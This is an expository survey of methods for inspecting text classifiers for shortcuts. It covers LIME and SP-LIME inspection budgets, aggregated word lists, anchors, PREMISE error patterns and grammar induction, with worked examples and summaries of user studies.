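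In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their first answer. Naming the highest-scoring word changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 percentage points, while naming the highest-scoring sentence raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points.

The sentences made a difference, so GPT-5-mini wasn't ignoring explanations altogether. But they may have helped it answer the question rather than understand the model. Hong and Roth checked for this with another kind of explanation, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers, and by 18.2 points on average when predicting those of the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore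 had little to do with Llama in particular. Hong and Roth didn't report the same check for sentences, and they leave open how closely a language model's predictions match those of people.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a related study by the same researchers, found that language models' written explanations of their own answers did help both human participants and simulators predict further answers, though how much they helped depended on how the follow-up questions were constructed. A written explanation can state that "not" reverses "bad", which coloured words can't, but the model's account of its own reasoning may be false.

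## Inspection budget: how many explained texts a person would have to read

Even with a perfect explanation of one text, including every interaction, a person can't be sure how the model will treat the next. A model that ignores "Host" in one forum post may rely on it in another, and a person can find out only by looking at more posts. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this problem when they introduced LIME, and they represented users' time and patience as a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to look at.

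### How often a rare rule turns up

Suppose a classifier follows some bad rule in a share $p$ of all texts, and a person reads explanations of $n$ texts drawn at random. The chance of meeting the rule at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the rule acts in 1 per cent of texts and a person reads ten explanations, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the person would have to read 299. A single sighting can look like an accident, but a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rule at least three times requires about 630 texts.

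In one of LIME's experiments, people took an average of 3.6 minutes to work through ten explanations, or about 22 seconds each. The table assumes that pace.

| Share of texts where the rule acts | Chance of meeting it in 10 texts | Texts for a 95% chance of one sighting | Texts for a 95% chance of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 (10 minutes) | 61 (22 minutes) |
| 1% | 9.6% | 299 (1.8 hours) | about 630 (3.8 hours) |
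| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2,995 (18 hours) | about 6,300 (38 hours) |

Reading the explanations of 100,000 texts would take 600 hours, or fifteen 40-hour weeks. Computing them would take a laptop about 83 hours, at the three seconds per text that LIME needed for a random forest in 2016.

By the same formula, if someone reads ten explanations and finds nothing suspicious, they could still have missed, by chance, a rule that acts in as many as 26 per cent of texts (at the 95 per cent confidence level). After 299 explanations with nothing suspicious, that figure falls to 1 per cent.

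These numbers hold only if the reader recognises the rule every time it applies. A reader who misses it half the time needs 598 texts instead of 299. Readers are likely to miss a rule that combines words, because the highlights don't show the combination. The pace of 22 seconds is also optimistic for such rules, since it comes from people who only had to mark irrelevant words.

Reading only the texts that the classifier got wrong could save time and reveal some faults, but it can miss a shortcut such as "Posting", which often produces correct predictions on the data at hand. "Posting" was easy to find by random sampling because it appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts. Ten random texts would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one that contained it.

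### How SP-LIME chooses which texts to show

Random sampling wastes part of the budget on explanations that resemble each other. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed SP-LIME, short for submodular pick, which chooses $B$ texts whose explanations together show as many important words as possible. It works as follows:

1. Run LIME on all $n$ texts in a collection. Put the results in an explanation matrix $W$ with a row for each text and a column for each word. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute value of word $j$'s score in text $i$, or zero if the word isn't in the explanation.
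2. Give each word an overall importance, $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. A word that helps to explain many texts gets a high value.
3. Define the coverage of a set of texts $V$ as the total importance of all words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\bigr]\,I_j.$$

4. Look for the set of at most $B$ texts with the highest value of $c$.

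The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a word counts once no matter how many of the chosen texts contain it.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. SP-LIME instead uses a greedy method, repeatedly adding the text that increases coverage most until it has $B$ texts. The result always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, meaning that a text never adds more to a set than it would to a subset of it. Each step therefore closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap to the optimum, and after $B$ steps at most $(1-1/B)^B\le 1/e$ of the original gap is left.

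The 63 per cent refers to SP-LIME's coverage function, not the share of the model's behaviour that the reader has seen. SP-LIME saves reading time but not computing time, because its first step explains every text in the collection.

### Why "not bad" adds nothing to SP-LIME's coverage

Suppose LIME explains three short film reviews with the scores below, where a positive score counts towards the positive class and words not listed score zero. The classifier classifies the first two reviews as negative and the third as positive.

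| Review | not | funny | tedious | bad | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not funny, just tedious" | −0.40 | +0.16 | −0.49 | | |
| "Bad plot, awful acting" | | | | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| "Not bad" | +0.60 | | | −0.17 | |
| Importance $I_j$ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The first review has coverage $1.0+0.4+0.7=2.1$, the second 1.7 and the third 1.9, so SP-LIME picks the first. The second review would then add 1.7, while the third would add only 0.9 because the reader has already seen "not", so SP-LIME picks the second. The third review now adds zero, since "not" and "bad" have each appeared once.

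With a budget of two, the reader sees "not" and "bad" each count against a film, but never sees the review where together they count in its favour. In a large collection, SP-LIME would choose any text with even one new word ahead of a review whose only new feature was the phrase "not bad". It might still pick such a review by chance if the review also contained important words that no chosen text had shown.

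One could fix the function by giving $W$ a column for each pair of words. The greedy method and its guarantee would still apply, and a "not bad" column would make the third review worth showing. But a vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs, and the reader would still see only $B$ texts.

### What people achieved with six or ten explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested SP-LIME's selection with simulated users. They added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least 5 percentage points on test data. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer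 predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, it made the right choice more often with SP-LIME's selection than with a random one, especially when it saw only a few explanations. The faults in this test were frequent, since about three quarters of the reviews contained at least one artificial word if the words occurred independently.

The first experiment with people again used the posts about Christianity and atheism. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared two support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained one on the original posts and the other on the same posts after removing many misleading words by hand. To see which worked better on other text, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

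| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers had the higher accuracy on the usual test set. Participants saw explanations of both classifiers side by side for six posts, with six words in each explanation ($B=K=6$). The four settings, with 100 people in each, combined explanations from LIME or a simpler word-removal method with posts chosen at random or by the submodular pick. Most people identified the better classifier in every setting. They did much better with the submodular pick than with random posts, and better with LIME than with the simpler method.

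In the second experiment, people tried to improve the worse classifier. Each participant saw ten explanations with ten words each and marked the words that a classifier of religious texts shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the classifier without those words. Ten people took part in the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five new people removed words from each of these, and another five did the same for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 final classifiers.

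Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and it rose more when SP-LIME selected the posts than when they were picked at random. The three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of reading. Participants removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random posts. Three rounds can show at most 300 words, so participants rejected a large part of what they saw. They also largely agreed on which words to remove, since 174 of the 200 were chosen by at least half of them.

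A budget of six or ten texts was therefore enough to find serious faults, and the choice of texts made a difference. But conditions were favourable, because the misleading words were common and each was absurd by itself. The classifiers' features were single words, so neither classifier could treat "not bad" as a phrase or use word order. Deleting a word is also the right repair only if the word is misleading wherever it occurs, so deleting "not" could not have fixed a wrong treatment of "not bad".

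### Averaging explanations into one list of words

A computer can summarize all the explanations for the person, most simply as a list of words with their average scores. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, note that many common tools offer such lists, averaging the absolute values of each feature's scores, although the underlying methods were not designed for a global view.

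Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared three ways to combine LIME's scores:

- **LIME's own importance** is the $I_j$ that SP-LIME uses. It favours words that occur often, so "the" can rank high on the strength of thousands of tiny scores.
- **Average importance** divides the sum of absolute scores by the number of explanations in which the word has a score. It favours rare words, and it penalises a word that matters a lot for one class but little elsewhere.
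- **Homogeneity-weighted importance** multiplies $I_j$ by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is high if the word's scores are concentrated in texts of one class, and low if they are spread over several classes.

To test the lists, they removed words from each text in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. LIME's own importance did only slightly better than a random order, both for an LSTM that classified 3,000 review sentences by sentiment and for a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Average importance and homogeneity-weighted importance both did clearly better. Average importance was slightly ahead on sentiment, and homogeneity-weighted importance led by a wider margin on the 20 topics. This result casts some doubt on SP-LIME, which uses the weakest of the three rankings to select the words a reader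 should see.

A reader can't tell from any of the lists in which contexts a word has its effect. Among the three reviews above, "not" lowered the score of one and raised the score of another.

| Word | Plain average, with signs | LIME's own importance | Average importance | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | +0.10 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| bad | −0.41 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| awful | −0.64 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
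| tedious | −0.49 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| funny | +0.16 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

If the scores keep their signs, the two effects of "not" nearly cancel, and with −0.5 and +0.5 they would cancel completely. Absolute values prevent this and rank "not" first or second, but they no longer show whether its effect is positive or negative. With homogeneity weighting, the weight of "not" drops to zero because it influences both positive and negative reviews, which spreads its scores over both classes. An exact zero is less likely in a larger collection, but the weighting always lowers the weight of words whose effect depends on their neighbours.

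### Faster lists, and what "not" does in them

Lists like these require explaining every text, which can be slow. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) used anchors, which here are single words that nearly always preserve the prediction when a language model replaces other words in the text. Finding the anchors in 10,000 documents at first took almost two days. Better code reduced this to a little over an hour, and further shortcuts made the calculation up to 30 times faster. For example, the program keeps a provisional list of the top words and skips any word that can no longer enter it. It can show this list within seconds and improve it as it runs.

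Mor and colleagues also proposed a ranking that favours neither very common nor very rare words. With their settings, and before a final smoothing step, a word's score for a class is

$$2\times(\text{its share of all anchors})-(\text{its share of all other words}).$$

The word "the" makes up a large share of the other words, so it ranks low even if it is sometimes an anchor by accident. For a model that detects spam among toy reviews, the top words for genuine reviews were "not", "but", "disappointment", "broke" and "small". A list based on averages for the same class started with "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding", which are rare and of little interest.

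The "not" at the top of the list is hard to use by itself, since it could come from "not worth the money" or "could not be happier". One of the time-saving steps excludes stop words, the very common words that many programs discard as uninformative. The published list without stop words therefore omits "not", so a reader wouldn't suspect that the model responds to negation.

Readers can test listed words that affect the classifier on their own across the whole collection. Mor and colleagues wrote short sentences around words from their lists and appended them to every document of the opposite class. Adding "I was a bit disappointed with this game's performance" lowered the spam model's accuracy by 32 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when "unsatisfied" replaced "disappointed". Adding "It is just a small item" lowered it by 60 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when "usual" replaced "small".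 The documents had at most 200 characters, so one added sentence was a large change, but the much smaller drops after replacing a single word show that the listed word made the difference. Mor and colleagues left lists of multi-word terms to future work because there are so many candidates.

Some methods group explanations rather than presenting each one separately or combining them all into one list. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) builds a tree with LIME explanations of single texts at the bottom, groups of texts with a shared explanation in the middle, and one explanation of the whole dataset at the top. A reader can choose the level that fits their inspection budget. SpRAy, described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), similarly groups the attribution maps of many inputs to find the different strategies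 a model uses. If a method groups texts by word scores alone, it puts two texts with the same scores together even if the model combined their words differently.

### A global word list helped where local explanations did not

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether local or global explanations teach people more about a model. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do this with only about 60 per cent accuracy, so participants had few expectations of their own to rely on. A BERT model reached 89.8 per cent, and a logistic regression, a linear model with one weight per word, reached 87.8 per cent.

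Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident or changed its prediction. The edits could not change the review's description of the stay. For example, participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but not make up a complaint about unfriendly staff. The model's output updated as they typed. Words were highlighted only in the training reviews, so the test reviews measured what participants had learned.

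Arora and colleagues took the global explanation from a linear "student" model, which they trained to imitate BERT's predictions on another 13,700 hotel reviews. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2 per cent of them. One group of people saw training reviews with words highlighted according to the student's weights. Another group saw the same highlighted reviews and a list of the 20 words with the highest weights for each class. Each group had about 25 people.

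| Explanation of BERT during training | Test reviews where the prediction changed | Average fall in BERT's confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's word weights | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's word weights and word list | 31.6% | 23.6 |

LIME and Integrated Gradients made no significant difference at test time. Participants given the student's weights and the word list changed a share of the predictions that was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the group without explanations (95 per cent interval 10.8 to 26.6). The weights alone had a smaller effect, with an interval that just included zero. About one in five of the participants' edits involved a word from the list.

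The student's advantage over LIME likely comes from the 13,700 reviews behind each weight, which spared participants from working out which words matter in general from 20 highlighted reviews. It can't come from showing how words combine, because the student gives each word one fixed weight and can't represent "not bad" any better than LIME can. The study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the larger number of reviews, since the word list was also an extra display that the LIME group didn't have.

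For the logistic regression, the highlighted weights were the model's actual weights, so they left out no interactions. Participants still guessed its predictions correctly only 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent without explanations. Complete word scores for a handful of texts were not enough for people to predict even an additive model. None of the explanations of BERT, including the word list, improved people's guesses either, so a person can learn which words affect a model's output without being able to predict its decisions.

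Solving one of the two problems thus leaves the other in place:

| | One text | Many texts |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients | averaged lists, linear student |
| Words acting together | SPEX, HEDGE | patterns checked on a whole collection |

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An inspector who suspects a particular shortcut can pick out texts that contain it, but one with no suspicion has to read a sample, and most texts in a small sample won't contain a rare shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the second situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85 per cent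 of them to that class.

They then compared attribution maps, which highlight parts of an image the way word scores highlight words, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When flawed models were given images with the tag, their maps resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with scores from 0.47 to 0.88 depending on method and task. So the maps could confirm a visible signal that the inspector knew to look for, but they were unreliable for the blurred background even when the inspector knew to look for it.

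Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of flawed and sound models on images without the tag and concluded that the maps don't reveal the fault. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But an inspector normally has no sound model for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag can't show the tag. The maps also often highlighted the tag for models that didn't use it.

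Adebayo and colleagues showed 200 people the predictions of a dog-breed classifier and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible misleading signals. The table gives median ratings for three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad, a gradient-based attribution method; TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names; and a ranking of the most influential training images.

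| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating, but only to the middle of the scale. With a warning, only TCAV brought the rating below the middle.

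LIME's best-known image experiment had a more encouraging result. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. Ten explanations were ample in this case because the shortcut was visible and decided every prediction.

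The results of Adebayo and colleagues may not fully apply to text, where a reader can at least recognise a highlighted word. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also argues that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown signals. But samples that don't contain the shortcut pose the same difficulty whether the shortcut is a word or a hospital tag.

### Auditing with and without a named suspicion

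An auditor looking for social bias can list the suspect words in advance. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, examined hate-speech classifiers for bias by race, gender and religion. They measured each prediction's unfairness directly, by replacing the words for one group with those for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether high scores for the group words identified the unfair predictions.

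With the better methods, the scores tracked unfairness, though not equally well for every model. For race, the highest correlation between score and unfairness was 0.66 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. When 4,000 of Qwen's predictions were ranked by gradient length and the top half was flagged, the average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other. Nobody has to read an explanation to do this, so the inspection budget doesn't matter once someone has named the words.

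Wang and colleagues also had six annotators look at explanations of 48 predictions and rate how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The ratings correlated best with measured unfairness, at 0.43, when the explanations were leave-one-out scores without their signs. With signs, the correlation was 0.34, and for one gradient-based method it was slightly negative. No group rated the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations added beyond the texts themselves.

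The scores did not help choose the fairest of several models. None of the methods consistently matched the simpler test of swapping the group words in a few hundred validation texts and measuring the change. When an auditor knows what to look for, a direct test like this can take less work and be more reliable than an explanation.

Language models could read far more explanations than people can. They could also judge the predictions without explanations, which Wang and colleagues tested. Qwen3-4B marked only 86 of the 4,000 predictions as biased, and these were less unfair on average than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B marked 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points against 2.35 for the rest. Ranking by gradient length still separated the more unfair predictions from the others much better.

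More recent work uses language models to condense many explanations into a short list for a human auditor. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the pieces of sound that explain a classifier's decisions. Audio-language models describe these pieces in words, and another language model extracts the concepts that recur. The auditor reads these concepts instead of individual explanations and doesn't need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) replace individual explanations with rules that a language model proposes and software can check on every text.

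## Patterns that hold across a whole collection of texts

If an explanation highlights "not bad" in a review, the reader learns something about that review. A pattern is a condition that software can check on every text, such as "contains both 'not' and 'bad'". Its count is the number of texts that meet the condition, and its coverage is their share of the collection. If the texts have correct labels, the pattern also has an error rate, which is the share of matching texts that the classifier gets wrong. Software can calculate these figures without anyone reading the individual explanations. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reviews contain both words and the classifier gets 60 of those 200 wrong. The pattern then has a coverage of 2 per cent and an error rate of 30 per cent.

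A pattern can therefore combine words and describe many texts at once. Useful patterns are hard to find, however, because a 20,000-word vocabulary has about 200 million possible word pairs.

### Anchors: rules that start from one text

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addresses a weakness of LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. When an LSTM classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, LIME gave "not" a positive score, which is misleading for a review containing "not good". An anchor is a set of words from the text that almost always keeps the prediction the same when the other words change. The anchor is "not" and "bad" for the first review, and "not" and "good" for the second.

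The precision of an anchor $A$ is the probability that an altered copy $z$ of the text $x$ keeps the original prediction, given that it contains every word of the anchor:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\Pr\bigl[f(z)=f(x)\,\big|\,A\subseteq z\bigr].$$

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the anchor with the highest coverage. The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every copy.
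2. Add each word of the text in turn, which gives one candidate rule per word.
3. Estimate the candidates' precision by running the classifier on altered copies, and spend most of the runs on candidates whose ranking is still uncertain.
4. Keep the ten best candidates, extend each by another word, and repeat.
5. Among the rules that very probably reach the required precision, return the one with the highest coverage.

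Coverage means the share of altered copies that contain the anchor, which can differ greatly from the share of real texts that contain it. The 2018 paper replaced words with similar ones, but Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the software by default replaces each word outside the anchor with an unknown-word token half of the time, so an anchor of $k$ words has a coverage of $2^{-k}$. An anchor made up of "not" and "bad" has a coverage of 25 per cent, however rarely the two words occur together in real reviews. To learn how much of a collection an anchor describes, one has to count the texts that contain it.

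In one study, 26 students predicted a model's answers to questions about two images after seeing one explanation, and could answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. With anchors, they made predictions for only 32 and 27 per cent of the questions, compared with 72 and 54 per cent with LIME. But 93 and 99 per cent of their predictions with anchors were right, compared with 58 and 76 per cent with LIME. In Hase and Bansal's later experiment, anchors had no clear effect on how well people predicted the output of a film-review classifier.

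Ribeiro and colleagues also select a few anchors that together apply to as many examples as possible, whereas SP-LIME counts the words shown. For a model trained on prison records, a single anchor covered 4.8 per cent of the examples on average, and ten selected anchors together covered about half.

### What an anchor leaves out

Lopardo and colleagues tested anchors on classifiers with known rules. One of them returns "positive" if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. If the review has five occurrences of "very", however, at least one remains in $1-2^{-5}$, or 96.9 per cent, of the altered copies. "Good" alone then reaches the required 95 per cent, and "very" is dropped from the anchor although the rule still requires it. With four occurrences the figure is 93.8 per cent, so "very" stays in the anchor. The default software's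 results matched this calculation, apart from some random variation.

An anchor can also leave out a second rule that the classifier uses. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares a classifier that looks for "good" with one that looks for "good" or for both "not" and "bad". For a review containing all three words, both classifiers have the anchor "good", because that word is sufficient. By contrast, for rules of the second classifier's form, LIME gives all three words positive scores.

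An anchor can also contain several words that don't interact. Suppose a classifier gives one point each for "great" and "fine" and predicts "positive" at two or more points. Its score is additive, but the anchor needs both words to secure the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, the search essentially adds the words with the largest positive contributions until the precision is high enough. When a classifier is very confident, many different anchors are precise enough, and the software picks among them more or less at random.

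### PREMISE: patterns in a classifier's mistakes

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents PREMISE, an algorithm that analyzes a whole collection of texts instead of a single one. It takes texts marked as correctly or wrongly classified and looks for word combinations that are much more common in one group than in the other. It needs nothing from the model except the classifications.

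In one toy example, a model that answers questions about pictures gets "How many ducks are in the picture?" and "How many roosters are in the puddle?" wrong, but "Are there many ducks playing?" right. "Ducks" and "many" each occur in both the wrong and right groups, but "how" and "many" occur together only in the wrong group.

A PREMISE pattern is a list of conditions that must all hold. Each condition requires either a specific word or exactly one word from a set of alternatives. For example, a pattern can require "what" and exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour". The words can appear anywhere in the text and in any order, so PREMISE can't distinguish "3 out of 10" from "10 out of 3".

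To choose among possible patterns, PREMISE uses the minimum description length principle, which prefers the set of patterns that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Imagine telling someone which words occur in which questions, when that person already knows which questions the model got wrong. Specifying which $n$ of $N$ questions contain a word takes $\log_2\binom{N}{n}$ bits. A pattern allows one message for all its words, split by group:

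$$\log_2\binom{N_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}}}+\log_2\binom{N_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}}}.$$

The message is short if nearly all occurrences fall in one group. But the sender must also describe the pattern itself, so a pattern has to shorten the message by more than the length of its own description.

Suppose there are 50 wrong and 50 right answers, and the questions use 200 different words. "How" and "many" occur together in 12 questions and nowhere else.

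| The 12 questions | Two separate words | One pattern | Cost of describing the pattern | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong, 0 right | 99.8 bits | 36.8 bits | about 34 bits | about 29 bits |
| 6 wrong, 6 right | 99.8 bits | 47.8 bits | about 34 bits | about 18 bits |

As the second row shows, two words that always occur together save bits even if they have nothing to do with the mistakes. PREMISE therefore also applies Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split would be by chance, and rejects candidates with a probability of 0.01 or more. The first split has a probability of about 0.0001 and passes, while the even split fails. The test alone would not be enough either, because up to two million of 200 million unrelated pairs could pass by luck.

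Checking every possible set of patterns is infeasible. PREMISE starts with single words and tests four kinds of additions: a word, a pair of words, an existing pattern plus a word, or two existing patterns merged. It adds the candidate that saves the most bits and repeats until no candidate saves any. It searches for alternatives to a word only among the word's five nearest neighbours in a separate model of word similarity. This search can miss the best set of patterns.

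### How well PREMISE finds patterns

In artificial data with 1,000 features and planted combinations of two to five features, PREMISE scored close to 1 on an F1 measure that gives credit for fragments of a pattern. Among established methods, subgroup discovery mostly scored below 0.4 and Cortana mostly below 0.6. Several competitors returned thousands of patterns when only a few existed. Hedderich and colleagues also planted 12 patterns in about 3,400 real sentences and added noise to the labels. PREMISE stayed above 0.92 on the ordinary F1 measure, but fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 without Fisher's test. These patterns were only in the data and labels, unlike the planted rules used to test word scores, so the experiment tests the search but not whether the patterns explain a model's predictions.

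PREMISE found 29 patterns that went with wrong answers by a model called Visual7W in a set of 28,032 questions about pictures, while a decision tree trained on the same data produced 4,309. The 29 included "how, many", the colour questions above, and "on, wall, hanging". The newer model LXMERT also failed on "how many" questions, but PREMISE found no patterns about colour or position among LXMERT's mistakes. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) notes that other researchers had already identified the counting problem by hand.

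Some patterns associated with correct answers revealed faults in the dataset. The answer to questions containing "who", "took" and "photo" is nearly always "photographer", so these questions are easier than they sound. For questions containing "clock" and "time", the expected answer is usually the unknown-word token because the model's vocabulary is too small, so a useless answer is scored as correct.

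In a further experiment, Hedderich and colleagues tested whether the patterns could help repair a model that marks the names of people, places and organisations. The model had an F1 score of 0.93 on the news texts it was made for, but 0.61 on a more varied collection. They retrained it on 240 sentences, about five for each of the 50 strongest patterns, and its score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after retraining on randomly chosen sentences. Some of the patterns, such as "Wall, Street", reflected different labelling conventions in the two collections, so part of the gain may come from learning the new conventions.

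### Grammar induction and the movie-rating shortcut

PREMISE looks for words in any order, whereas *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) uses a grammar to look for phrases, including those in which different words play the same role. A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of symbols. For example, one rule might expand a symbol into a number symbol followed by "out of 10", and another might replace the number symbol with a specific number.

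Nobody writes these rules by hand. Friedman and colleagues fix the number of symbols at 96 and train the grammar to make the sentences in a dataset as probable as possible, without looking at the labels. They then calculate the most likely tree for each sentence. Every symbol in the tree, with everything below it, forms a subtree that covers a run of adjacent words. A subtree becomes a yes/no feature $Z$ of a text, and its mutual information with the label $Y$ measures how much the feature tells us about the label:

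$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\log_2\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

In IMDB film reviews, a single symbol in the grammar generated nearly all the ratings that reviewers write into their texts. Earlier work had documented numerical ratings as a shortcut in this dataset, but the grammar also captured letter grades and stars.

| Pattern | Training reviews | Share with the more common label |
|---|---|---|
| Negative ratings, such as "4/10" | 429 | 96.8% negative |
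| "3 out of 10", "4 out of 10" or "1 out of 10" | 41 | 100% negative |
| "My grade" followed by D, F or C | 33 | 100% negative |
| Positive ratings, such as "8/10" | 486 | 98.8% positive |
| "My vote is eight" or "my vote is seven" | 40 | 100% positive |
| Film lengths, such as "30 minutes" | 1,412 | 76.7% negative |

It is easy to miss bad ratings when reading a sample of reviews. If the collection has 25,000 reviews, a random sample of ten has a 16 per cent chance of including at least one of the 429 with bad ratings.

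Mutual information depends on both how reliable a pattern is and how often it occurs. In a collection of 25,000 reviews, half of them negative, the group of negative ratings carries about 0.014 bits about the label. Film lengths are a weaker clue but occur more than three times as often, so they carry almost as much, 0.013 bits. The three "out of 10" ratings occur only in negative reviews, yet carry only 0.0016 bits. A rare shortcut can therefore rank low even if it always predicts the label correctly, and the rating pattern ranks high partly because the grammar groups its many forms under one symbol.

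For datasets of sentence pairs, Friedman and colleagues use a grammar that builds both sentences from one tree. It can represent a pattern in which, for example, "man" in the first sentence becomes "woman" in the second. In the inference dataset SNLI, such opposites in the subject occurred in 1,235 training pairs, and 91.1 per cent of those pairs had the label "contradiction".

### Correlation in the data and use by the model

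The figure of 96.8 per cent comes from the reviews and their labels alone, so Friedman and colleagues would have found the same pattern whatever classifier someone later trained on the reviews. A classifier could ignore the ratings and still get those 429 reviews right from the other words. The main objection to mining patterns from a collection is that a pattern can correlate with the labels without the model using it.

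PREMISE's output depends on the model, since different models make different mistakes. But a model that fails on "how many" questions may do so because it can't count, not because those two words mislead it. In that case, it would also fail on "What is the number of ducks?"

One indirect test uses texts where the pattern points to the wrong label. Friedman and colleagues trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on SNLI and on pairs of questions from the website Quora. For 17 of the 18 patterns tested, BERT was more accurate when the label agreed with the pattern than when it didn't. They then simplified the SNLI patterns to see whether the grammar contributed anything. The table shows how this worked for the "man/woman" pattern.

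| Version of the pattern | Training pairs labelled "contradiction" | Other training pairs | BERT's accuracy, label agrees | BERT's accuracy, label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites in matching positions | 1,127 | 108 | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| One word in each sentence, anywhere | 2,178 | 1,121 | 95.5% | 81.1% |
| The word in the second sentence only | 10,243 | 18,129 | 88.2% | 84.2% |

The simpler versions match more pairs but are less informative about the label and about where BERT fails, so the relation between the words matters on SNLI. On the Quora questions, the grammar adds little to simple pairs of phrases.

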